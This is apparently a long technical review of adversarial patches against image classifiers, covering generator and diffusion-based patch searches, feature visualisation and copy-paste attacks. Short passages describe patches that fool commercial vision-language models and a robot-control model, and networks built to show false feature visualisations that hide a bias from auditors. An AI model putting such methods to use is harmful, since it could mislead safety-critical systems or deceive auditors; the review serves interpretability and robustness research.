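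Around the same time as Hu and colleagues, Doan, Xue and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet classifiers in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*. They trained a small generator on 945 pictures of flowers from the web, then searched its latent space for a flower that would make a classifier report a target class on any picture. Using 100 photographs for the search, they found flowers that worked on 94% to 95% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures while covering 10% to 20% of each picture. Random flowers had much less effect, raising the classifier's overall error rate on 1,000 pictures from 21% to 30%. In a survey of 250 people, 90% said the patches looked natural, compared with 12% for patches like those of Brown and colleagues.

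These flowers are strong attacks, but they are weaker evidence of shortcuts than a reader might infer from the numbers, because the search had no term to stop a flower from resembling the target class. Doan and colleagues state that they chose targets at random, yet three of the four ImageNet targets in their main results are custard apple, artichoke and pineapple. An artichoke is a flower bud, so it is not very surprising that a network would mistake a flower for one. In their face recognition experiments, however, a flower made the network identify other people as Barack Obama, which resemblance cannot explain.

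### What diffusion models changed

Casper and colleagues expected the method to improve as generators improved. Diffusion models have since largely replaced generators like BigGAN. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps, usually guided by a written description. In a diffusion model, the latent is the noisy picture at one of these steps, in compressed form.

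Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, were the first to make patches for object detectors in this way. At each step of their search, they added noise to the current patch, about halfway to pure noise, and had the model remove it, guided by a fixed description. They then updated the patch using the detector's gradient, which they passed back through the denoising steps. They found that without strong guidance from the description, the patch tended to lose its natural look.

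Later work gave the attacker more control. In *BadPatch* (2024), Wang, Ma and Jiang start from a picture of their choice, compute a noisy latent from which the diffusion model would reproduce it, and change that latent within a fixed limit. They use only the second half of the denoising process, because over a full run small changes grew until the picture no longer showed the same thing. They report that their patches look natural and are about as strong as the best unnatural ones. *UV-Attack* (2025), however, found a tradeoff between realism and strength when it compared patches made with and without strong guidance from the description. Guidance gave more natural dogs and horses, but the attack's loss fell more slowly and the unguided patches ended up stronger.

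Most of this work reveals little about learned associations. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes four projects, including BadPatch, that use diffusion models to generate patches or similar attacks, and all four target object detectors. The usual aim is to make the detector miss a person. A successful attack shows that the detector failed, but not that it took the patch as evidence for something else, because the search had no target class.

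A few groups have used diffusion models for diagnosis. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) generates whole pictures that, for instance, make two classifiers disagree as much as possible. It found systematic errors in classifiers based on CLIP. *Diffexplainer* (2024) generates pictures for features inside a network and compares them with human judgements of which features are spurious. The two agreed in many cases but not all. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards pictures that lie between the true class and a wrong one, based on the observation that photographs which classifiers get wrong often contain features of the wrong class. Its pictures fooled other networks more often than earlier attacks did, and looked more like natural mistakes.

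*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two entries that modified the feature-level method. The task was to help people find faults that the organisers had planted in a classifier. One team changed the weights of BigGAN, whereas the original method changes only $\delta$, and kept a loss term that penalises resemblance to the target. Another team made a patch much as Brown and colleagues had, used CLIP to describe it in words, and had a diffusion model redraw it from the patch and the description. The redrawn pictures were the most realistic in the competition, but the diffusion model can add details that the classifier never responded to.

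### Vision transformers

Most of the classifiers so far are convolutional, so each unit in their early layers responds only to a small area of the picture. A vision transformer divides the picture into tiles and lets all of them exchange information from the first layer. This could make the transformer harder to fool with a small patch, or easier, because one tile can influence all the others.

*Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) adapted a method for convolutional detectors to four vision transformers fine-tuned to detect whether a picture showed a person. The patches were meant to keep some resemblance to a natural image, and they made the networks miss between 40% and almost 100% of the people. The most resistant network had been pre-trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. An otherwise similar network pre-trained on the 1,000-class version missed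 66%. Since the patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture, some of these errors may have come from hiding the person.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made much smaller patches and chose the target class. They trained a generator to turn an ordinary picture into a patch that stays close to the original. They then placed the patch on the part of the attacked picture that a separate network's gradients suggested mattered most for the target class. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that the attacked network labelled as the target when the patch was 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture.

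| Network | Type | Chosen location | Random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 99.7% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 97.8% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 98.4% | 2.7% |
| Swin-B/16 | Transformer | 99.3% | 6.7% |

Transformers were therefore as easy to fool as convolutional networks when the patch was in the right place, and mostly as hard to fool when it was not. Another transformer, ViT-B/32, was fooled 98% of the time by a patch in the centre but only 33% of the time by one in the chosen location. Patches that depend this much on location are a poor basis for a rule such as "a bee plus a traffic light gives a fly". They are also not disguised, since in all four rows of the table, a classifier shown only the patch assigned at least 89% of the patches placed at the chosen location to the target class.

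### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in words. It usually combines a vision encoder, often one from the CLIP family, with a language model. *PhysPatch* (2025) contains examples in which the same patch, added to different driving scenes, made six commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba report a stop sign. Newer models have since replaced all six. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) states that nobody had yet investigated patches against vision-language models, but *PhysPatch* already had.

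The PhysPatch patches show parts of a stop sign, while patches from competing methods often look like noise and transfer less well to other models. This fits the idea that the features different networks share are the readable ones. But the PhysPatch patches are weak evidence of a shortcut, because a patch that looks partly like a stop sign gives a model some reason to report one.

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) measured how well patches transfer between vision encoders, using infrared pictures and four encoders of the CLIP family. Patches optimised on OpenAI's CLIP fooled that encoder 94% to 100% of the time, but their average success rate across the encoders tested was 31% to 51%, depending on the pictures. Patches optimised on Meta's version averaged only 13% to 28%. Much of what such a patch exploits therefore seems specific to one encoder, even among encoders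 with similar designs and training.

The same search also works with targets other than a class. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attacks a model that controls a robot from camera pictures and written instructions, and the target is a movement. The attacker uses a diffusion model to optimise one natural-looking patch over many scenes, guided either by the robot model's gradients or only by the robot model's predicted movements.

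## Why do random transformations and a generator make the patch readable?

The attack objective rewards only the wrong answer, so it does not favour a patch that a person can describe. Feature visualisation has the same problem. Researchers using this technique optimise a whole image to activate one neuron or raise one class's score, to see what the network responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that unrestricted optimisation produces noise and fine patterns that strongly activate the neuron but do not occur in photographs. They attributed part of this to layers that skip positions as they scan the image, because such layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient that carry over into the image.

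Casper and colleagues counter this in two ways. The random transformations remove patterns that work only in one exact position, and the generator makes unnatural patterns hard to produce.

### Averaging over random shifts

Brown and colleagues took the averaging over transformations from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who call it expectation over transformation. Their search looks for an altered picture $x'$ that solves

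$$\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_{\text{targ}}\mid t(x'))-\lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

where $t$ is a random transformation, $P$ is the classifier's confidence and $d$ measures how different the altered picture looks from the original $x$.

The effect on fine patterns is easiest to calculate for a single row of pixels and a model that only multiplies pixels by weights and adds up the results. Suppose the weights rise and fall in a wave with frequency $f$, and the attacker adds a striped pattern with the same frequency. If the light stripes fall on the positive weights, the pattern raises the score as much as it can. If the pattern moves by half a period, the light stripes fall on the negative weights and lower the score by the same amount. In general, a shift of $s$ pixels multiplies the effect by $\cos(2\pi f s)$. If the shifts are spread evenly over a width $w$, the average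 effect is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2}\cos(2\pi f s)\,ds=\frac{\sin(\pi f w)}{\pi f w}$$

The same factor multiplies the pattern in the gradient averaged over the shifts. For shifts spread over 8 pixels, it has these values:

| Period of the pattern | Share of the effect that remains |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 97% |
| 32 pixels | 90% |
| 16 pixels | 64% |
| 8 pixels | 0% |
| 6 pixels | −21% |
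| 4 pixels | 0% |

The minus sign means the average gradient points the wrong way for a pattern with a period of 6 pixels. Patterns with a period below 8 pixels keep at most 22% of their effect in either direction.

A real convolutional network applies the same detectors all over the picture, so a fine texture such as fur can activate them wherever it lands. Random shifts therefore remove patterns that depend on exact alignment, but they leave textures that the network can detect anywhere. Blur weakens fine textures. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces a pattern with a period of 4 pixels to 29% of its strength, while a pattern with a period of 64 pixels keeps 99.5%. But the attacker can compensate by making the fine pattern stronger. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the picture.

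Their results also show that averaging does not by itself make an attack readable. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class, and tested them under random rotations up to 22.5 degrees and random changes in size, position, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target class in 96.4% of the tests. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. To a person it was still clearly a turtle, partly because the $d$ term kept the changes small. Brown and colleagues' patches had no such limit, but they too were busy and hard to describe.

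The averaged patterns seem to contain something more general than a trick that works for one class. When the classifier did not label the turtle "rifle", its next most common answers were "revolver" and "holster". It often labeled a baseball altered to be classified as "espresso" as "coffee" or "bakery".

### What the generator filters out

The generator changes the direction in which the patch can move. For a step of size $\eta$, an attack on pixels changes the patch by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the pixel gradient. An attack through the generator changes $\delta$ by $-\eta J^{\top}g$, where $J$ is the table $J_G$ from the chain rule. To a good approximation, the patch then changes by

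$$\Delta p\approx-\eta\,JJ^{\top}g$$

Multiplying the pixel gradient by $JJ^{\top}$ strengthens patterns that the generator produces easily and removes those that no change in $\delta$ can produce. For example, suppose that moving $\delta$ by one unit in one direction adds 3 units of a reddish disc to the patch, while moving it by one unit in another direction adds only 0.1 units of a checkerboard. Then $JJ^{\top}$ multiplies the disc component of the gradient by 9 and the checkerboard component by 0.01, so the checkerboard needs a gradient 900 times as large to grow equally fast.

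Researchers call this kind of restriction a generative prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used one for feature visualisation in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. To find an image for the class "candle", for instance, they kept the classifier and the generator fixed and changed only the generator's input numbers, so the search could return only images the generator could produce.

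Casper and colleagues' method is less restrictive, because $\delta$ changes activations inside the generator. The search can push these to values that BigGAN would never reach on its own. The remaining layers still turn them into an image, and they produce shapes and textures much more readily than noise, but the image need not resemble anything BigGAN normally generates. This helps the search find odd mistakes. A generator that produced only perfect photographs of ImageNet objects might never combine coloured balls in a way that makes the classifier mistake a bee for a fly.

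A prior that is too strict can therefore hide the very faults that a researcher is looking for. *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (2017) describes the problem for a search that balances the classifier's confidence in a class $c$ against the probability $p(x)$ of the picture under a model of natural images:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\big[\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(x)\big]$$

If the model of natural images is too loose, the result can be far from any real picture. If it fits its data too tightly, the search can miss interesting failures of the classifier. For example, suppose the classifier is 90% confident that an ordinary photograph of a fly shows a fly, and 99% confident that a strange picture with coloured balls does. The search chooses the strange picture only if the image model gives it a probability $p(x)$ at least 91% of the ordinary one's, which is unlikely.

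Olah and colleagues considered images made with a learned prior the most photorealistic, but noted that it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which came from the prior. Telling them apart takes further tests on the classifier.

### Classifiers that resist adversarial examples

The disguise terms also make the patch more readable, because they use adversarially trained networks to evaluate what it looks like. Casper and colleagues linked the clearer patches to earlier findings, by Engstrom, Ilyas and others, that such networks tend to learn more interpretable representations. Changing a picture by following an adversarially trained classifier's gradient tends to add recognisable parts of the class, rather than the noise that an ordinary classifier's gradient adds.

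*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation that starts from the common assumption that natural pictures occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel combinations. A change along the surface turns one natural picture into another, while a change that leaves the surface produces something unnatural, such as noise. The gradient $g$ of a class score can be split into a part along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ that points away from it.

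Now add faint random noise $u$, with variance $\sigma^2$ for each pixel, to a natural picture. The score changes by about $g\cdot u$, and the average square of this change is $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$. If the noise contains only its unnatural part, $u_{\text{off}}$, the average square is $\sigma^2\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$. For very faint noise, therefore,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}=\frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

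The left side is the share of the classifier's sensitivity that is to unnatural changes, and the right side is the share of its gradient that points towards them. The two are equal, so if a classifier ignores unnatural changes, its gradient must consist of natural ones.

Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to all changes, whether or not they are natural. Srinivas and colleagues argue that networks still become less sensitive to unnatural changes than to natural ones because the ordinary training loss rewards sensitivity to whatever distinguishes real pictures of different classes. The easiest way for a network to become less sensitive overall is therefore to do so in directions in which real pictures never vary. The researchers confirmed this for networks trained in three ways, including adversarial training, and found that networks less sensitive to unnatural changes had gradients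 more like those of a model that generates pictures.

This theory explains why the gradients look natural, but they may also show more than the object. Srinivas and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier's gradient highlights only the parts of a picture that carry information about the picture's class. They add that the background may carry such information too when a dataset has many diverse classes. ImageNet is such a dataset, so even an ideal classifier's gradient could include the grass around a cow.

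### Leaving out one part at a time

Casper and colleagues tested the parts of their method by comparing seven versions of the patch search. One had all the parts, and four each lacked either the generator, the discriminator term, the entropy term or the term that penalises resemblance to the target. Another kept the generator but had no disguise terms. The last had neither the generator nor the disguise terms, which made it the same as the method of Brown and colleagues.

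For each version, they made universal patches for random target classes until 250 had passed a disguise test, meaning that the attacked network did not assign the patch alone to the target class. They recorded the share of patches that passed. For those 250, they measured the network's average confidence in the target class over 100 source pictures. As a stand-in for realism, they used the confidence of another network, Inception-v3, in its own label for the patch.

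The pixel method of Brown and colleagues was the weakest attack of the seven and had the third-lowest share of successful disguises. Some of the other versions were worse than their rivals on both measures, while others were stronger attacks but had fewer successful disguises. The weights of the disguise terms control this tradeoff. The full method and the version without the discriminator term produced the most realistic patches. The discriminator term therefore added little realism, perhaps because the generator already favours realistic images. Leaving out any other part made the patches less realistic.

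Surprisingly, the pixel method was the weakest, even though an attack on pixels can in principle produce any patch that a generator can. This is probably because the generator makes good patches easier to find. Patches made of coherent shapes may also work better on new pictures than patches made of fine patterns, but this experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The same experiment gave the baseline of 0.0024 for shrunken photographs of the target class. Patches cut from the middle of such photographs reached 0.0018. With 1,000 classes, the average would be 0.001 if the insert had no effect. A small picture of the target is therefore almost useless as a universal attack, so the patches that reached much higher confidence must contain something the network responds to far more strongly than a normal example of the class.

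The experiment can't show what the transformations contribute, because all seven versions used them. All seven also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels and started from an image made by the generator. Some of the pixel patches kept a faint resemblance to that starting image, which probably made them look more natural. The measure of realism is the weakest part of the comparison, because it uses a network's confidence in place of a person's judgement, and the images were designed to fool networks. Casper and colleagues relied on their own impression that the full method gave the best disguises.

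### Readable images without a generator

If a generator were necessary, methods without one would produce only noise. Several of them produce recognisable images.

Olah and colleagues moved, resized and rotated the image slightly at every step, shifting it by up to 16 pixels and then again by up to 8. An image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and their program adjusted the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. It scaled the waves to match natural pictures, in which a wave's typical strength is roughly proportional to its period. The formula $JJ^{\top}g$ applies here too, with the list of scaled waves replacing the generator. With plain gradient descent, each wave grows in proportion to the square of its period, so a pattern with a period of 64 pixels grows 256 times as fast as one with a period of 4. The resulting images show recognisable things such as fur, eyes and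 balls, but they don't look like photographs. Adjusting waves seemed to reduce fine patterns even with every other restriction removed.

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) optimise the pixels directly, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. They tried 125 combinations of random transformations and settled on much stronger ones, with rotations of up to 180 degrees, changes of size of up to 30% and shifts of up to half the image. Their prototype for "academic gown" shows a light-skinned face, while the one for "mortarboard" shows only a faint face. From this they predicted that a face would make the network mistake mortarboards for gowns. The network recognised 92.3% of mortarboards without a face and 70.5% of those with one, and its average confidence in "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. They also predicted that the network would recognise gowns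 less often on darker-skinned people. It recognised 60% of gowns on darker-skinned people and 72.5% on lighter-skinned people. With about 50 pictures in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance, but they also found that ImageNet's training photographs contain mostly lighter-skinned people.

It is hard to explain why these prototypes are less busy than the pixel patches in the previous experiment, since both methods use random transformations and penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The prototypes' stronger transformations may be the reason. Size could also matter, because a prototype fills the whole image, while a patch has to outweigh the rest of a photograph from within a small square.

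Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, come closest to photographs. They start from CLIP and search for an image whose list of numbers is close to that of a written description. They build the image as a sum of layers $P_r$ with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224:

$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The program adjusts all the layers at once. The single number per colour in the 1 × 1 layer changes all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient combines the gradients of all of them, while a number in the finest layer gets the gradient of only one pixel. Broad shapes and colours therefore grow first, as they do with the scaled waves. At every step, the program also shifts the image by up to 56 pixels in each direction and adds noise.

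Fort and Whitaker's comparison of three versions bears directly on the role of the transformations. Optimising the pixels alone gave noise. Adding shifts, noise and a group of three CLIP models gave the image some structure but no coherence, and adding the layers as well gave natural-looking pictures. The layers were not enough without the shifts and noise either. Fort and Whitaker illustrate this with pictures but do not measure it. They also found some CLIP models particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason.

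A generator is thus sufficient but not necessary. The successful methods all build the image in a way that favours coarse, natural structure, and use random transformations to remove patterns that still depend on exact alignment. However, the methods without a generator did not have to solve the harder problem of disguising the patch, because their images are meant to look like the class or description they are optimised for. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* adds that prototypes may miss an unusual feature when the network has learned many natural features for the same class.

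### Readable images can still mislead

A person may understand an image and still learn little about the network from it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) measured how much people learn from the synthetic images that Olah and colleagues' method produces. Participants studied images that strongly activate one part of a network, then predicted which new pictures would activate it. With synthetic images, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With natural photographs, they were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident, and the advantage was the same for experts and lay people.

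Olah and colleagues point out that a natural photograph contains both what activates a neuron and things that merely appear alongside it, while optimisation tends to keep only the cause. Photographs of flies would also be unlikely to reveal that a model counts traffic lights as evidence for "fly".

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and built networks whose feature visualisations are completely unrelated to what they do with photographs. Their trick relies on the fact that synthetic images are easy to tell from natural ones. A small built-in classifier did so with 99.49% accuracy. If $e$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and $k$ is a very large number, the manipulated neuron works roughly like this:

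$$A=\max\big(0,\,F-k(1-e)\big)+\max\big(0,\,D-ke\big)$$

For a photograph, the second term is zero and $A$ equals the normal neuron $F$. During feature visualisation, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $D$, which the attacker can design to show anything. One demonstration used the Mona Lisa for one neuron, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another method gave all 512 neurons of a layer in a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the accuracy. A model's owner could do something similar to hide a bias from an auditor.

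Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1 that nobody had tampered with, which is the kind of network most researchers study. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by photographs and visualisations of the same class. They used a rank correlation, which is high if the same neurons are the most active in both cases. In the first two thirds of the network, photographs of crocodiles were no more similar to a crocodile visualisation than to photographs of flowers or pizza. They became more similar only in the last third. The network therefore processes visualisations largely differently from photographs, even though it assigns both to the right class. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a network, feature visualisation cannot reliably predict its behaviour. They still think the technique is worth pursuing, and suggest building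 networks whose structure makes it more reliable.

Tagade and Rumbelow replied that this difference comes from the method of visualisation. They compared their prototypes for 11 classes with the average activations of 100 photographs of each class. In a ResNet-18, the average rank correlation was 0.54 for prototypes, 0.50 for individual photographs of the class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. InceptionV1 gave similar results. This is a real improvement, but the comparison favours the prototypes, because an image that combines the typical features of a class should be closer to the class average than a single photograph with its own background and lighting. They had also chosen their transformations to maximise this correlation, although on a different class. They accept that their method does not protect against deliberately manipulated networks. They argue that the limitation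 shown by the proof also applies to ordinary testing, because two networks can classify every test picture the same way and the next one differently.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image to match the distribution of activations in real reference photographs, instead of maximising a neuron's activation. It sorts the activations of both in each channel and moves the image's largest towards the photographs' largest, the second largest towards the second largest, and so on. This discourages repeated patterns, which would produce too many high activations. For neurons inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the neuron under study. Without this, an image for a neuron that detects beaks might include grass because birds often stand on it. The images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods, including for people in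 a user study, but all the methods had trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

This brings back the problem of a prior that is too strict. The reference photographs for a class are random pictures of that class, so a visualisation of "fly" should resemble photographs of flies. That makes it a better summary of what the network normally responds to, but probably less useful for finding unexpected associations, such as one between traffic lights and the "fly" class.

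Unlike a feature visualisation, an adversarial patch has to change the network's answer on real photographs, so its effect is not in doubt. But the patch is still a synthetic image, and the network may process it in an unusual way. This is much less likely with a photograph of a traffic light, which is one more reason to follow up a patch with a copy-paste attack.

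## How does a synthetic patch lead to an attack with natural images?

The patch search produces strange pictures that make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Somebody then has to work out which real objects these pictures resemble. In their first experiments, Casper and colleagues did this by hand.

### From patch to photograph

1. They chose a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly.
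2. They generated several class-universal patches. They left out the disguise terms, because they wanted to find associations and had no need to hide the target.
3. They looked through the patches for an object or colour that kept recurring.
4. They found natural images of it.
5. They pasted these into photographs of the source class, of which ImageNet's validation set has 50, and recorded the classifier's confidence in the target class.

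Casper, Nadeau and colleagues needed several patches because the search often fails and each patch has details of its own. In the instructions published with their code, they recommend always running multiple trials. A coloured circle may be an accident if it appears in one patch, but it probably has something to do with the classifier if it appears in most of them. The researchers also compared different kinds of attack, showing two examples each of square patches, region attacks and generalised patches for each pair of classes. All of these came from the same generator, BigGAN, so a recurring detail could still be something that BigGAN happens to produce easily.

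The search can adjust a synthetic patch until it works, but a copy-paste attack has to use a natural image, such as a photograph of a traffic light, as it is. Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman (2022) point out in *One Thing to Fool them All*, an earlier version of the same paper, that this makes copy-paste attacks more restricted. They consider these attacks especially interesting for the physical world, because each one suggests a combination of real objects that a classifier might get wrong.

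### The bee and the traffic light

The patches that turned bees into flies contained coloured circles. Billiard balls, beads and sweets also fit that description, so choosing a traffic light as the natural image required interpretation. In the paper's opening example, the classifier was 55% confident that the original photograph showed a bee, but 97% confident that it showed a fly once a traffic light was pasted in.

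The softmax formula gives a minimum for the size of this effect. The ratio of two classes' confidences is $e^{s_t-s_s}$, where $s_t$ and $s_s$ are the scores of the target and source classes. Before the paste, "fly" had at most 45%, so the ratio of fly to bee was at most 0.82. Afterwards "bee" had at most 3%, so the ratio was at least 32. The traffic light therefore raised the score for "fly" relative to "bee" by at least

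$$\ln\frac{0.97/0.03}{0.45/0.55}\approx 3.7$$

This is a large shift, but the classifier was already unsure about the photograph. If it had been 99.9% confident in "bee" and 0.1% in "fly", a shift of 3.7 would have left it 96% confident in "bee". Making the two classes equally likely would have taken a shift of 6.9.

Casper and colleagues tested two other pairs the same way. The patches that turned Indian elephants into African elephants had a lot of blue in them, so they pasted in blue objects. The patches that turned pufferfish into lionfish suggested butterfly wings. These ideas were only guesses before the test, and the figure shows each with a question mark ("Traffic Light?"). The table shows the classifier's reported average confidence in the target class.

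| Source → target | Suggested by the patches | Before the paste | After the paste | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee → fly | Traffic light | 30% | 87% | 15 |
| Indian → African elephant | Blue colouring | 44% | 73% | 3 |
| Pufferfish → lionfish | Butterfly wings | 2% | 46% | 44 |

The odds are $p/(1-p)$ for a confidence $p$. Since the confidences are averages, the last column is only a rough guide, but it gives a different ranking from final confidence. The butterfly wings led to the lowest final confidence of the three, but the initial confidence was almost zero, and they had the largest effect. The blue objects had the smallest effect. The classifier was already close to undecided about those elephants, which is understandable because the two classes are so similar.

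The blue objects also leave more doubt about what the classifier responded to, because any pasted object has a shape as well as a colour. Testing blue objects of several shapes, and the same objects in another colour, would help separate the effect of colour from that of shape.

### Six photographs out of fifty

Each average in the table covers only six photographs. Casper and colleagues tested each attack on 50 and show the six with the highest final confidence in the target class. This selection favours photographs that the classifier was already close to misclassifying, which is probably why its confidence in "fly" for the bee photographs was 30% before anything was pasted in.

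The other 44 bee photographs scored no higher than the lowest of the six, and they could all have scored close to zero. The average over all 50 could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 87% for the bees, 9% to 73% for the elephants, and 6% to 46% for the pufferfish. Casper and colleagues call these attacks class-universal, but the published averages would also fit an attack that works on about one bee in eight.

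They also tried up to ten natural images for most of the attacks. Each extra image is another chance to succeed by luck, but ten is far fewer than a computer could try, and a single photograph of a traffic light, for example, would be a poor test because it might be dark or blurred.

### A prediction that came true

A plausible description of a patch is easy to find, because a person who looks at an odd picture for long enough will usually see something in it, whether or not the classifier responds to that thing. The description is also written after the patch is made, so it only has to fit what is already there. Pasting in a natural image tests the description, which implies that a picture no program has optimised will push the classifier towards one particular class out of 1,000. If the patch really works through a pattern that people don't notice, there is no reason to expect a photograph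 of a traffic light to have the same effect.

Some invented numbers show how much a success is worth. Suppose a researcher thinks that a description has a 20% chance of being right. Suppose also that a photograph of the thing described causes the mistake half the time if the description is right, and one time in 20 if it is wrong. After one success with one photograph, the odds that the description is right are

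$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\frac{0.5}{0.05}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=2.5$$

or a probability of 71%.

Now suppose the researcher tries ten photographs and reports only that at least one worked. This is almost certain to happen if the description is right, but it also happens 40% of the time if the description is wrong, provided the attempts are independent. The first ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and the probability that the description is right rises only from 20% to 38%. Reporting how many of the ten worked would be much more informative. Five successes would be about 4,000 times as likely with a right description as with a wrong one, although photographs of the same kind of object are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

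How surprising the predicted answer is matters too. The classifier already gave "fly" 30% confidence on the six bee photographs, so "fly" was an obvious wrong answer if anything disturbed the picture. Pufferfish were a harder test, because "lionfish" started at 2%. But a lionfish's striped, spread fins look a little like a butterfly's wings, so that mistake is less strange than a traffic light making the classifier mistake a bee for a fly.

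One of the predictions failed. In the final version of the paper, Casper and colleagues also tried to make the classifier mistake traffic lights for flies. Their follow-up on automated attacks describes the natural images they found for this as unsuccessful. This counts in the method's favour because it shows that readable patches do not guarantee a working paste. The follow-up also calls the earlier copy-paste attacks simple proofs of concept that depended on human interpretation and trial and error.

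### Why the source class matters

The patches for turning traffic lights into flies differed from those for turning bees into flies, even though the target was the same. The loss explains why. If $s_j$ is the score of class $j$, $p_j$ the classifier's confidence in it and $t$ the target class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\begin{cases}p_j-1 & \text{if } j=t\\[2pt] p_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

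The search can improve the patch by raising the target's score or by lowering the scores of the classes the classifier currently favours. For a picture of a bee, the main score to lower is the one for "bee".

Suppose that adding an insect's wing to a patch raises the scores for "bee" and "fly" by the same small amount $\epsilon$. On a bee photograph with 90% for "bee" and 5% for "fly", the loss changes by

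$$(0.05-1)\,\epsilon+0.90\,\epsilon=-0.05\,\epsilon$$

On a photograph of a traffic light, where both insects have a confidence near zero, it changes by about $-\epsilon$, so the wing is 20 times as useful against traffic lights as against bees. Most of what makes a fly look like an insect therefore helps little in the search for a bee-to-fly patch, which favours anything that supports "fly" without also supporting "bee", as coloured circles apparently do.

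According to Casper and colleagues, the main advantage of their method over those that start from a neuron is that researchers can choose any source and target class. In practice, they had the clearest success when the two classes were somewhat related.

Copy-paste attacks should be easier between related classes, because the classifier often already has some confidence in the target and a small increase is enough. It has almost no confidence in "fly" when shown a photograph of a traffic light, and pasting in a small natural image rarely raises that confidence enough to change the prediction.

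A small traffic light can raise the score for "fly" or lower the score for "bee" without coming close to making "fly" the answer on its own. The rise in confidence doesn't show which of these happened, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

### Images made for one class alone

To find out whether a simpler tool would have given the same ideas, Casper and colleagues compared their patches with class impressions, which are feature visualisations of a single class's score produced without a source picture. They made the impressions with the Lucent software package, much as Olah and colleagues did, and compared six images for the source class with six for the target class.

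The impressions were optimised successfully, and the classifier gave each of the six fly images 100% confidence for "fly". But the fly images contained only limited evidence of anything like a traffic light, and the African elephant images were no bluer than the Indian elephant images.

The gradient may again explain this. Maximising $s_t$ alone gives the target class a weight of one and every other class a weight of zero, so the wing counts in full even though it supports "bee" just as strongly. Images for two similar classes will then share most of their content. Casper and colleagues make the same point about elephants, and suggest this may be why their own attacks revealed the blue and the class impressions did not.

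The comparison is somewhat unfair to earlier methods. Casper and colleagues based it on the work of Carter and colleagues, who subtracted one class's attributions from the other's. Class impressions don't include this subtraction, so a person has to do it by eye. An activation atlas might have done better on bees and flies.

The comparison also relies on the judgment of the researchers, who knew what they were looking for and were comparing a rival tool with their own. Casper and colleagues at first found it plausible that some features in the fly images resembled traffic lights and that some in the lionfish images resembled an admiral butterfly's wings. In the final version of the paper, they reported "limited evidence" for the traffic lights. Knowing the answer makes faint traces easier to see, so their failure to find any extra blue in the African elephants is fairly convincing, but their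 verdict on the traffic lights is less so. To reduce this bias, they could have asked several people who had never seen the patches to describe both sets of images, then pasted in whatever each set suggested.

For associations that do not depend on the source, class impressions may be enough. In two examples from Casper and colleagues, patches aimed at "barbershop" showed the stripes of a barber's pole, a sensible feature for a classifier to use, but patches aimed at "bikini" showed light skin, which the classifier should not rely on. They acknowledge that ordinary feature visualisation could have found both associations.

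## Can the search be automated, and how strong are the attacks it finds?

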